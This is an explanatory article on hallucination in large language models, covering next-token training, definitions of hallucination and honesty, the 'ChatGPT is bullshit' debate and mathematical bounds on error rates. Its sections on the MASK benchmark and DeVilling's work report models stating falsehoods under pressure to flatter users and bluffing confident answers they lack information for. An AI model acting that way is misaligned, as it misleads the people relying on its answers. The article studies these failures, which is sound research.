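# Hallucination and indifference to truth in large language models

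## How language models are trained, and what indifference to truth could mean

A large language model is a computer program that estimates what text is likely to follow a given stretch of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose, but some of their answers are false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

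Researchers call such statements hallucinations. A common explanation is that language models are indifferent to truth because they have learned to produce text that resembles human writing, and a false sentence can resemble it as well as a true one. This explanation combines three claims, about how developers score a model during training, what the finished model contains, and what determines its answers. One of these claims could be true while another is false, and understanding why requires some knowledge of how training works.

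### Predicting the next token

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Before training, the model's internal numbers, called weights, are random. In the training cycle that Greene (2026) describes in *Compression and Intelligence*, the model assigns probabilities to each token of a real text in turn, a formula converts those probabilities into a penalty called the loss, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the text would have been a little more probable. Developers repeat this over a very large collection of documents.

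The usual loss is cross-entropy, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, and the overall loss is the average over all tokens. A token that received a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that received 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, so the overall loss is low when the model gave high probability to what the writer wrote. The loss is measured in nats, or in bits if the logarithms are to base 2.

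Greene points out that the same quantity measures compression. It is the average number of bits per token that someone with access to the model would need to store the text exactly. A falsehood that the model predicts well therefore takes as few bits to store as an equally predictable truth. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) also notes that pretraining supplies examples of fluent language with no "true/false" labels attached.

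### The capital of Australia

Suppose a training collection contains 100 sentences that are identical except for one word. Seventy name Canberra as the capital of Australia, which is correct, and 30 name Sydney. Let q be the probability that the model gives to Canberra, with the rest going to Sydney. Its average loss on that word is

loss = −(0.7 × ln q + 0.3 × ln(1 − q)).

The loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is about 0.61 nats. A model that put 0.99 on the right answer would have a much higher loss, because its loss on each of the 30 Sydney sentences would be 4.6 nats. In a second case, the proportions are swapped, and 70 sentences name Sydney.

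| Probability given to Canberra | Loss if 70 sentences name Canberra | Loss if 70 sentences name Sydney |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 3.23 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 3.23 | 1.39 |

The losses are calculated without using any facts about Australia. The second column contains the same losses as the first, in reverse order. In the second collection, the best model favours Sydney, and its loss is the same as that of the best model in the first.

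This example leaves out the context that real sentences come with. Suppose 60 of the original 100 sentences come from atlases and encyclopedias, which all name Canberra, and 40 come from forum posts, of which 10 name Canberra and 30 name Sydney. A model that distinguishes the two kinds of source can put nearly all its probability on Canberra in an atlas and only 0.25 on it in a forum post, which lowers its average loss from 0.61 to about 0.22 nats. A model can therefore reduce its loss by identifying the kind of document, and since some kinds are more reliable than others, distinguishing true from false can reduce it too. The loss still contains no term for truth, and the best prediction in the forum posts remains Sydney.

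### From text predictor to assistant

Everything described so far is part of pretraining, the first stage. It produces a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it might produce another question, as in a list of exam problems. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, on human ratings of its answers, or on automatic rewards, such as those from a program that checks the result of a calculation.

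Opinions differ on how much each stage contributes. Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, holds that the other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training gives access to it. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets OpenAI's published losses as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. On that reading, nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer.

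Post-training can score a model on something other than how well it predicts the next token. A reward that checks answers against the correct result gives no credit for a wrong answer, however natural it sounds. A human rater, however, may well prefer a confident falsehood to an admission of ignorance. An argument about indifference to truth that is based only on next-token prediction therefore leaves out part of how a present-day assistant is trained.

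### Hallucination, accuracy and honesty

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI defines it in nearly the same words, but some studies use the term differently. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers studying automatic summarization then applied it to anything in a summary that the source did not support, even if it was true. The term later came to include false statements about the world.

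Two examples from Liu and colleagues show the difference between contradicting a source and contradicting the world. In the first, an article reports that a company missed analysts' revenue expectations, but the model's summary is that the company exceeded them. In the second, a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and names Haruki Murakami instead of Jon Fosse, with no source to compare the answer with. The two standards can also conflict. Given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asked where Holmes lives, a model might answer that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher studying summaries could mark this answer as a hallucination, while one studying general question answering could mark it correct. Liu and colleagues conclude that anyone counting hallucinations has to specify what they treat as the truth and which source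 takes precedence in a conflict.

Outputs can also be compared with the training data. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calls an output an intrinsic hallucination if it is inconsistent with the input and an extrinsic one if it is inconsistent with the training data. It treats errors about the world as a separate problem, factuality. If a model's training data end in September 2023 and it states, after the 2024 Paris games, that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo, the statement is false but not a hallucination on this definition, because it agrees with the training data. Conversely, if a document places the 2024 games on Mars and the user asks what the document says, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination, even though the games were held there. The distinction helps engineers decide what to repair. For indifference to truth, the relevant comparison is with the world,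 because a model could agree perfectly with its training data and repeat every error in them.

Factual accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. It is easy to confuse with honesty, which compares a statement with what the speaker believes. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate the ideas with some simple logic:

- A system is truthful if, whenever it states something, that thing is true.
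- It is honest if, whenever it states something, it believes it.
- It is undeluded if, whenever it believes something, that thing is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful. Honesty alone guarantees very little about the facts.

All of this requires some way to attribute beliefs to a model. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) infer beliefs from behaviour. They first give the model a task that pressures it to state something false. Then they ask it about the same fact three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions where the answer is yes or no. If the answers are consistent, they treat them as the model's belief and compare that belief with what the model stated under pressure. If the answers conflict, they record no belief.

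One of their propositions concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. Suppose a model gives that figure whenever someone asks neutrally, but puts the rate below 5% when a user wants a flattering press statement. That model is accurate but dishonest. A model from the second Australian collection that answers every neutral question with Sydney, and still does so when pressed to name another city, is honest but inaccurate. Accuracy and honesty can also vary separately in real models. Across 27 models available by early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Their notion of belief is thin, however, because it is based only on which answers a model gives consistently, not on anything inside the model.

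A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Cross-entropy pushes a base model toward a kind of calibration. In the Canberra example, any probability other than 0.7 raises the loss. But this calibration is to the training text, which matches the facts in Kalai and colleagues' analysis because they assume error-free training data. In the collection where 70 sentences name Sydney, the best model gives Sydney a probability of 70%. This matches the documents perfectly, but the model is wrong every time it gives that answer.

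Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Bang and colleagues note that it prevents hallucinations without adding any knowledge. It also makes accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, a poor guide to how often a model misleads people. OpenAI illustrates this with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older model was slightly more accurate but gave almost three times as many false answers. Among only the questions each model answered, o4-mini was right about 24% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini about 46%.

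### Three claims of indifference

*Indifference of the objective* is the claim that the training score rewards predicting a false sentence exactly as it rewards predicting a true one. The claim would be wrong if the score changed when the facts changed but the text stayed the same. Cross-entropy on a fixed collection of text never changes in this way, so the claim is correct for pretraining, and no experiment is needed to establish it. For post-training, it depends on the reward. Checking a response against the right answer makes the reward sensitive to truth, but rating it for pleasant style may not.

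Truth can still affect what a model learns, because facts influence what people write. For example, people mostly write that Canberra is the capital of Australia because it is. True statements may also be easier to predict than false ones because they fit together better, which experiments can test.

*Indifference inside the model* is the claim that the trained model holds no internal distinction between true and false statements. Testing this claim requires measurement. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to sort true statements from false ones. If the probe still works on subjects and phrasings absent from its own training, that counts against the claim. But the probe might be detecting how often people write a statement rather than whether it is true, so popular falsehoods are useful test cases. One example is the belief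 that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, which Evans and colleagues mention as an error that the early model GPT-3 would repeat. If the probe classifies that statement as true, it is probably detecting how familiar the statement is.

*Indifference of the output* is the claim that what a model asserts does not depend on whatever internal signal it has for distinguishing true from false. The claim would be supported if a model asserted statements the signal marks as false just as readily and confidently as statements it marks as true. Evidence against it would include a model abstaining or hedging more often where the signal is weak, or changing its answers when researchers alter the signal. Systematic lying would also count against it, because a model's outputs must depend on the truth for it to avoid the truth reliably. Lying differs in this respect from bullshit in the philosopher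 Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech produced without concern for whether it is true.

Indifference to truth in a model's training objective, internal representations or answers implies little about the other two. A training objective that does not measure truth can still produce a model that internally distinguishes true statements from false ones, if the distinction helps it predict text. A model can also have this distinction without using it in its answers. The only safe inference is that a model without the distinction cannot base its answers on it.

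None of these observations would settle whether a model can care about truth at all. Suppose a model has a clear internal distinction between true and false statements, and its assertions always follow it. Someone could still deny that the model cares about truth, arguing that caring requires goals or having something at stake in being right. Someone else could reply that caring about truth is just a stable disposition to assert only what is true. This is a philosophical question because they would still disagree about what caring is even though they agreed about every measurement.

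## The philosophical argument that language models are indifferent to truth

The best-known argument that language models are indifferent to truth comes from *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a June 2024 paper by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow. Times Higher Education reported that people had read it more than 400,000 times. The title uses "bullshit" in Frankfurt's sense. The argument is based on how developers build a model, not on experiments, and concludes that the model is indifferent to the truth of everything it says.

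### Frankfurt's account of bullshit

In *On Bullshit*, Frankfurt (2005) asks what separates bullshit from lying. One of his examples is a Fourth of July orator who praises the United States as a blessed country whose founders acted under divine guidance. The orator wants his listeners to think of him as a patriot and hardly cares what they believe about the founders. He is not lying, because he is not trying to make them believe anything about American history that he thinks is false.

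Another example comes from Fania Pascal, who knew the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s. After having her tonsils out, she told him that she felt like a run-over dog. By her account, he replied in disgust that she did not know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt finds this absurdly intolerant, if Wittgenstein was serious, but he thinks the complaint has some basis. Pascal described her feeling without trying to get it right, which differs both from lying, since she did feel bad, and from trying to be accurate and making a mistake. Frankfurt takes this "indifference to how things really are" to be the essence of bullshit.

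A liar cannot be indifferent in this way. Someone who lies about how much money is in his pocket must have a belief about the amount and design the lie around it. The bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose. Most people treat the falsity of a statement as a reason not to make it, and someone who loves deception treats it as a reason to make it, but the bullshitter doesn't count it either way. Frankfurt concludes that bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lying, because the liar still responds to the facts, while the bullshitter can lose the habit of attending to them.

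Bullshit in this sense can be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing but is still a counterfeit because of how it was made. A speaker's error rate therefore does not show whether the speaker is bullshitting.

Frankfurt's descriptions of the bullshitter do not all agree. In much of the essay, bullshitting requires only a lack of concern for truth. Later he adds that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive people about what he is doing, by posing as someone who wants to report the facts. The orator fits both descriptions. Pascal may have shown a lack of concern for truth, but it is hard to believe that she was trying to deceive anyone about her knowledge of injured dogs.

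### Soft and hard bullshit

Hicks and colleagues use this mismatch to distinguish two kinds of bullshit, which they define as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to whether it is true. It is hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about what he or she is trying to do, as when a student wants to sound as if he has done the reading. Otherwise it is soft bullshit, as when someone talks for the sake of talking.

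They regard it as established that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. Their argument for this can take the following form:

1. Developers design ChatGPT to produce likely continuations of a text, which read as though a person wrote them.
2. Nothing in this design aims at truth. True sentences often come out, but only because they are often the likely ones.
3. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
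4. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths or to hide them.
5. If it has some, they match its design, so it intends to produce convincing text and does not intend to convey truths or to hide them.
6. So ChatGPT does not intend to convey truths or to hide them.
7. A speaker who intends neither of these things is indifferent to the truth of what he or she says.
8. Whatever a speaker says with indifference to its truth is bullshit.
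9. Therefore, what ChatGPT says is bullshit.

When Hicks and colleagues set out the two cases, they mention only the intention to convey truths. The words "or to hide them" are added because a liar lacks that intention too. The addition seems faithful to their view, since they say elsewhere that ChatGPT cannot care about hiding the truth either.

The conclusion applies to correct answers as much as to false ones. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, the three philosophers write that ChatGPT is bullshitting "even when it says true things". They also address the objection to premise 4 that a rock has no intention to convey truths either, yet nobody calls rocks bullshitters. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like statements of fact, and that its makers designed it to be convincing.

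Whether ChatGPT also produces hard bullshit depends on whose intention to mislead counts. The intention could be the user's. For example, a student who submits a generated essay wants the marker to think that an interested person wrote it, and may not care whether it is accurate. ChatGPT would then be a "bullshit machine". Hicks and colleagues accept this description but find it incomplete, since a pen can also be used to write bullshit but is not called a bullshit machine.

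They also suggest, more tentatively, that the program itself may have the intention. One reason is that training resembles artificial selection, and some philosophers connect the directedness of human intentions with the functions that selection gives to things. If ChatGPT's function is to imitate a human speaker, then it is directed at seeming to have beliefs and an agenda, which is close to what the hard bullshitter attempts. They also appeal to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and wants. They argue that we can predict ChatGPT better by assuming that it wants to pass as a normal partner in conversation than by assuming that it wants to convey truth. They admit that these arguments depend on controversial views about the mind, but they are certain that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit.

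### "Hallucination" and "confabulation"

Hicks and colleagues want to replace "hallucination" with "bullshit" as the word for what chatbots do. A person who hallucinates has a perceptual experience of something that is not there, but a language model perceives nothing, so it cannot misperceive. The word also suggests that something unusual happened, although the model predicts tokens in the same way whether the resulting sentence is true or false. They think the word also leads engineers to the wrong fix. If the problem were misperception, connecting the model to a reliable source should fix it, and they report that attempts to do this had not worked well. They share the journalist Benj Edwards's worry that a company can use the word to blame its model for errors that are the company's responsibility.

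Edwards prefers "confabulation", which in psychology means filling a gap in memory with invented material, without intending to deceive. Hicks and colleagues object that this term too treats the model as if it had a human psychology. The term also implies that the model invents things only when it goes wrong, and otherwise remembers things and tries to report them.

The biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu had raised a different complaint in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting* (2023). They prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" but think both medical terms describe a malfunction. They argue that ChatGPT is working exactly as its makers designed it to when it claims that Mars has a population of 2.5 billion.

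Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshitting". They treat each word as a metaphor, which should help people understand one thing through what they know about another. A metaphor can fail because the two things are too unlike, because their parts do not correspond, or because the supposedly familiar thing is unclear. They find that "hallucination" fails in all three ways. Researchers disagree about what hallucinations are. Hallucinating requires conscious experience, and there is no evidence that chatbots have any. Hallucinations occur in perception, whereas a chatbot's false sentence comes from language production, which cognitive scientists usually class as a kind of action. "Confabulation" is little better. In its narrow sense, it means seeming to remember something from one's own past that never happened,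 and a chatbot has no personal past to misremember.

Pantsar and Fabry ask what anyone would lose by giving up mental metaphors for chatbot mistakes. If "bullshit" simply replaced "hallucination", researchers would lose a way of counting errors. OpenAI's definition of a hallucination implies nothing about perception, and researchers can count the statements that meet it. If the argument is right, "bullshit" covers everything a model outputs, including all the answers that o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini gave on SimpleQA, although one model was wrong far more often than the other. Someone who accepts premises 1 to 8 could therefore still need a word for the false answers. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge asks for concepts that target specific kinds of problematic output instead of blanket moral judgements.

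The fact that true and false sentences come from the same process is also weaker evidence of indifference to truth than it seems. A person who recalls a phone number and a person who makes one up both use a brain to produce digits, but recalling is very different from inventing. A language model predicts tokens both when it states a fact it has learned and when it invents one, but whether it handles the two cases differently depends on its internal activations.

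### Can something without a mind bullshit?

Many critics object that Frankfurt was describing people. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature website, argues that the paper misapplies his concept to a system that is not an agent. The distinction between soft and hard bullshit seems to answer this objection, because soft bullshit requires no intention to deceive. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, argues that the distinction does not go far enough.

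Her objection concerns the word "speaker". On the standard view in the philosophy of language, saying something requires intentions. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach can happen to spell "hi", but neither has said anything. If ChatGPT has no intentions, then it does not intend to convey truths, as premise 4 states, and its indifference to truth was supposed to follow trivially. But without intentions ChatGPT is not a speaker either, so premises 7 and 8, which are about speakers, do not apply to it.

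Fisher still thinks that Hicks and colleagues have noticed something important, and she proposes a definition that does not mention mental states. A system engages in *mindless bullshitting* when it responds to a request for facts, rather than fiction, with a statement that it has not assessed for truth. In her view, ordinary next-word prediction meets this definition because it estimates which words are likely without assessing the resulting statement. A system that checked its statements would not meet it, so language models do not inevitably bullshit.

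Her main example is a question about John Major, the British prime minister from 1990 to 1997. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when Major fell in a pond, an incident she had never heard of. It produced a story set in the summer of 1992, with press photographers and a soaked Major smiling good-naturedly. When she entered the same prompt in November, ChatGPT replied that there was no record of such an incident. Fisher does not know what had changed, and she notes that other users could still get false accounts from similar prompts. The two replies show that conclusions reached through the intentional stance are not permanent, since someone who assumed that ChatGPT wanted to convey truth would have predicted the October reply badly but the November one rather well.

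Fisher describes several guardrails that would count. Software could compare a draft answer with published sources before the user sees it, and remove or flag anything doubtful. It could detect that a prompt asks for facts and return a list of authoritative sources. It could also retrieve the answer from a document, or pass the question to another program. She says the bullshitting stops when ChatGPT uses Wolfram Alpha, a system that computes answers from stored data. If a user asks for the distance between two cities, Wolfram Alpha calculates it from their coordinates and ChatGPT puts the result into a sentence.

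Hicks and colleagues discuss the same connection and reach the opposite conclusion. They point out that ChatGPT writes its query to Wolfram Alpha the way it writes everything else, by estimating what such a query would look like, and that it can send the wrong query or misread the reply. Fisher knows about these failures, but they matter less to her because her definition requires only that the process take some account of truth. The source can be poor and the answer false. She even imagines a system that assesses its statements and releases only the false ones. This would be close to lying, so it would not be bullshitting. Since Fisher is concerned with what happens to a statement before it reaches the user, an unreliable check can satisfy her. The same check can fail to satisfy Hicks and colleagues, who want to know what the model is trying to do.

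Fisher's definition leaves open what counts as an assessment. People mostly check what they are about to say against memory, without looking anything up. If a model contains a signal that distinguishes true statements from false ones, and that signal affects which token comes next, it is unclear why using that signal should not count as an assessment when a check by separate software does. Fisher writes that models do not assess truth "as far as we know", and she acknowledges that much of their inner workings is opaque. Her claim about ordinary next-word prediction is therefore a hypothesis about the inside of the model, which researchers can test with probes.

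Bergstrom and Ogbunu concede that bullshitting implies an agency that models do not have, but suggest that the agency can belong to the designers. In their view, an algorithm bullshits when its creators design it to impress or persuade people without taking care that its output is true. In Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, the linguist Mark Liberman similarly calls the output of such systems Frankfurtian bullshit "by proxy". One of his readers replied that companies that misrepresent their products are liars, not bullshitters.

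On this view, whether a model's false answer is bullshit depends on how much care its developer took. If two models gave the same false answer and only one developer had tried to prevent it, only the other developer's model would have produced bullshit. That may be a sensible way to assign blame, but it attributes the indifference to the developer. It leaves open whether the model distinguishes true statements from false ones, or uses that distinction when it answers.

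Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, reviews Fisher's reply and two from 2025, one by Tigard and the other by Gunkel and Coghlan. He judges that each either fails to address the argument on its own terms or addresses only part of it. Fisher does change the terms, since she replaces Frankfurt's definition with her own. Routledge tries to refute the argument within its own framework, claiming that it has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims. He also presents evidence that calling chatbots bullshit undermines efforts to reduce the harm from students' use of them. That would be a reason to avoid the word in universities even if the argument were sound.

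### From predicting text to indifference

The central step in the argument is to infer from how developers design ChatGPT that it is indifferent to truth. One version of this step assumes that the model has no intentions, and the other assumes that it has some.

Suppose ChatGPT has no intentions. If that is enough to make it indifferent to truth, then a talking thermometer is bullshitting even when it correctly reports that the temperature is 21 degrees, because it intends neither to convey a truth nor to hide one. A defender of the argument would naturally reply that the thermometer's makers built it so that its reports follow the temperature. This is a good reply, but it concedes that a lack of intentions is not sufficient for indifference. Indifference then depends on whether the output depends on the facts, which for ChatGPT can only be found out by examining the system itself.

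Suppose that the model has intentions. Premise 5 assumes that they match its design, but a process that selects for one thing can produce something that responds to another. Natural selection favoured eyes because they helped animals to survive and reproduce, and eyes respond to where things are. The training score in pretraining favours likely text, but as with the atlases and forum posts, it could produce a model that keeps track of which statements are true. Anyone who grants that a model has intentions therefore has to find out which intentions training gave it, because premise 1 does not establish this.

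Premise 2, that nothing in the design aims at truth, is doubtful for a finished assistant. It holds for training with cross-entropy on a fixed collection of text. But ChatGPT also went through post-training, and Pantsar and Fabry list factual correctness among the aims of that stage. Human ratings are an imperfect means to this aim because raters can reward only what seems true to them, so a defender of the premise may fairly say that the ratings measure plausibility. That reply is weaker when the reward comes from a program that checks a calculation.

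The appeal to functions has the same problem. Hicks and colleagues say that ChatGPT's primary function is to imitate human speech. Routledge draws on several philosophical theories of function, including Larry Wright's from 1973, which holds roughly that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. By this standard, if OpenAI keeps one version of a model and discards another partly because its answers are more often right, then giving right answers is one of the model's functions. Sounding human may be another. Which function is primary depends on what developers reward and select, not on the fact that the model predicts tokens.

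Without further evidence, the argument supports only the claim that the pretraining objective is indifferent to truth. Extending that claim to post-training would require knowing the rewards. Indifference inside the model and indifference of its output are empirical claims, and neither the training score nor the lack of intentions establishes them. Hicks and colleagues write that where ChatGPT tracks the truth, it does so indirectly and incidentally. This is a plausible description of the pretraining score, but their paper does not contain the measurements needed to apply it to a trained model.

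### Bullshit without a bullshitter

A defender can grant most of this. Frankfurt allows that the facts may matter to the bullshitter's "interest in getting away with what he says". A politician who expects journalists to check his speech may get every figure right, but he would stop bothering if they stopped checking. Similarly, a model might distinguish true from false and use the distinction in its answers, but only as far as this improved its score. The defender can say that such a model is still indifferent to truth, because truth is useful to it only as a means to something else. Neither a low error rate nor a probe that finds a true/false signal inside the model would refute this.

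DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, develops a version of the argument that requires no mental states. On his definition, an assertion is bullshit when its force depends on the reward for impressing an audience and not on the evidence for it. Since this describes how something produces assertions, there can be "bullshit without bullshitter". DeVilling attributes bullshit in language models to post-training on human ratings. He argues that raters prefer complete, polished answers and mark down admissions of uncertainty, so models learn to answer confidently whether or not they have the information. In one of his examples, from October 2024, a user asked a commercial model for the current time in Tokyo, and it answered 3:47 PM. When the user pointed out that it had no access to real-time data, it agreed and apologised.

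This is the defenders' best answer. It avoids Fisher's objection about speakers, and it would explain why false answers sound so confident, which next-token prediction alone does not. Its weakness is DeVilling's claim that none of the signals in human ratings encode truth. A rater who looks up the answer will reward accuracy, at least sometimes. DeVilling's own remedy is to reward calibrated uncertainty, refusal where evidence is missing, and explicit sourcing. If that remedy can work, indifference results from particular rewards, and developers can change it.

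It is also unclear whether a disposition learned through rewards must remain only a means of getting them. Many children learn to tell the truth because adults praise them for it, and nobody concludes that they are indifferent to truth as adults. A trained model likewise answers most questions when no one is scoring it. The politician's indifference would show in what he said once the journalists had left, and the comparable test for a model is a case where the true answer and the rewarded answer differ. If the model gives the rewarded answer even though it has the information to give the true one, defenders of the argument gain evidence for their view. Researchers have since built measures for part of this question, such as the Bullshit Index, which compares what a model asserts with its internal confidence.

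## Mathematical results on why pretraining produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues prove in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" that a model can learn to produce false statements even when its training documents contain none. The result cannot apply to every model. A model that answers everything with "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only recites documents from an error-free collection. But both are poor at predicting new text, and pretraining rewards good prediction. The theorem therefore connects a model's error rate to how well its probabilities match the text.

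### Producing statements and judging them

Kalai and colleagues' proof compares producing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. Judging is a classification problem, and statisticians have studied for decades why classifiers make mistakes. The proof shows how to turn any language model into such a classifier. If the classifier is often wrong, a calibrated model must often produce errors.

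"Why Language Models Hallucinate" divides a finite set of plausible statements into valid ones (V) and errors (E). All the training text comes from V. In the paper's classification problem, Is-It-Valid, half of the test statements come from the same source as the training text and the other half are random errors. The classifier labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and labels it an error otherwise.

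Suppose that the only statements are about the birthdays of 1,000 people, and that new documents mention each person equally often. Ignoring 29 February, there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. The training documents cover 800 of the people. A model learns those 800 birthdays, giving each a probability of 1/1,000, and spreads the remaining 20% of its probability evenly over every date for the other 200 people. Each possible birthday for those 200 people gets 1/365,000, which is just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects 200 true statements. These make up 20% of the valid half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 10%.

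The theorem gives a lower limit on how often the model produces errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's output is above the threshold and how often real text is. In the example both figures are 80%, so δ is zero. The ratio |V|/|E| is 1/364, or about 0.3%. The model must therefore produce errors at least 19.7% of the time. Its actual error rate is 19.9%, because one guess in 365 is right.

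The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. When the classifier accepts an error, that error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with probability above 1/|E|. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

The argument uses calibration to handle valid statements that the classifier rejects. Valid text is half of the test, so doubling the rate of these mistakes gives the share of real text below the threshold. The share of the model's own output below the threshold is about the same, differing by δ. Only a little of that output can be valid, because there are at most |V| valid statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|E| there. The rest of the output below the threshold must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

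### Why the loss favours calibration

A model can avoid errors by being badly calibrated, but this raises its loss. If the model in the example gave 90% of its probability to the 800 birthdays it had learned and 10% to the rest, its error rate would fall from about 20% to about 10%, and δ would rise to 0.1. But 20% of new statements concern the other 200 people, so its cross-entropy on new text would be about 0.04 nats higher. If it gave all its probability to the 800 birthdays, it would make no errors, but its loss would be infinite as soon as a new document stated anyone else's birthday.

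Kalai and colleagues give a general version of this argument. They multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. At s = 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, the slope of the loss with respect to s has magnitude δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. A large model should be able to learn such a simple adjustment. The argument concerns the loss on new text from the same source as the training documents, since a model could do better on the training documents alone by memorising them.

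A small δ is a weak requirement, since a model that gave every statement the same probability would meet it. There is also some evidence that real base models are calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, but tested this on multiple-choice questions, where the model only had to divide its probability among four letters. Calibration over everything a model might state is much harder to measure.

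### Facts that appear only once

The number of missing birthdays was known in the example, but for a real collection, the documents must be used to estimate how much is missing. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's.

Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is 20%, because each of those 20 birds would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 99. The probability of meeting something new is called the missing mass. With a million independent samples, the estimate is within 0.6 percentage points of the missing mass at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution.

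Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this estimate to language models. One of their examples is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at Salumeria. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that generates such sentences from nothing will almost always be wrong. They proved that a model's hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in training, minus miscalibration and two terms that are usually small. If half of all posts about lunch appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it reports.

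The theorem covers arbitrary facts, meaning those that cannot be worked out from other facts in the collection, so it excludes arithmetic, which follows rules a model can learn. It also assumes that falsehoods far outnumber facts, and that no single unseen fact is much more likely than the rest. Kalai and Vempala's version does not include prompts or allow the model to abstain.

Kalai and colleagues added both. In their version, each question has one correct answer, which is equally likely to be any of the possible answers and is independent of the answers to other questions. A singleton is a question that the training data answer exactly once, not counting replies of "I don't know". The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". With a probability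 of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Suppose the singleton rate is 20%. The term 2/364 subtracts about 0.5 percentage points from that, and the next term, which allows for chance in the sample, depends heavily on N. The table gives the resulting limits for a perfectly calibrated model. The last column comes from a second part of the theorem, about a particular calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training data and guesses evenly among the dates for everyone else.

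| Training examples | Subtracted for sample size | Lowest possible error rate | Highest error rate of the model that memorises and guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The 7.7% figure is lower because the guarantee is weaker for a smaller sample, so it does not show that a model trained on a million examples makes fewer errors. With 10,000 examples, the guarantee is useless. Any miscalibration lowers these minimum rates further.

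The errors in the theorem are about facts that never appeared in the training data. Singletons matter because their number indicates how many such facts there are. The theorem does not claim that models get the singletons themselves wrong, and the model that memorises and guesses gets every one of them right.

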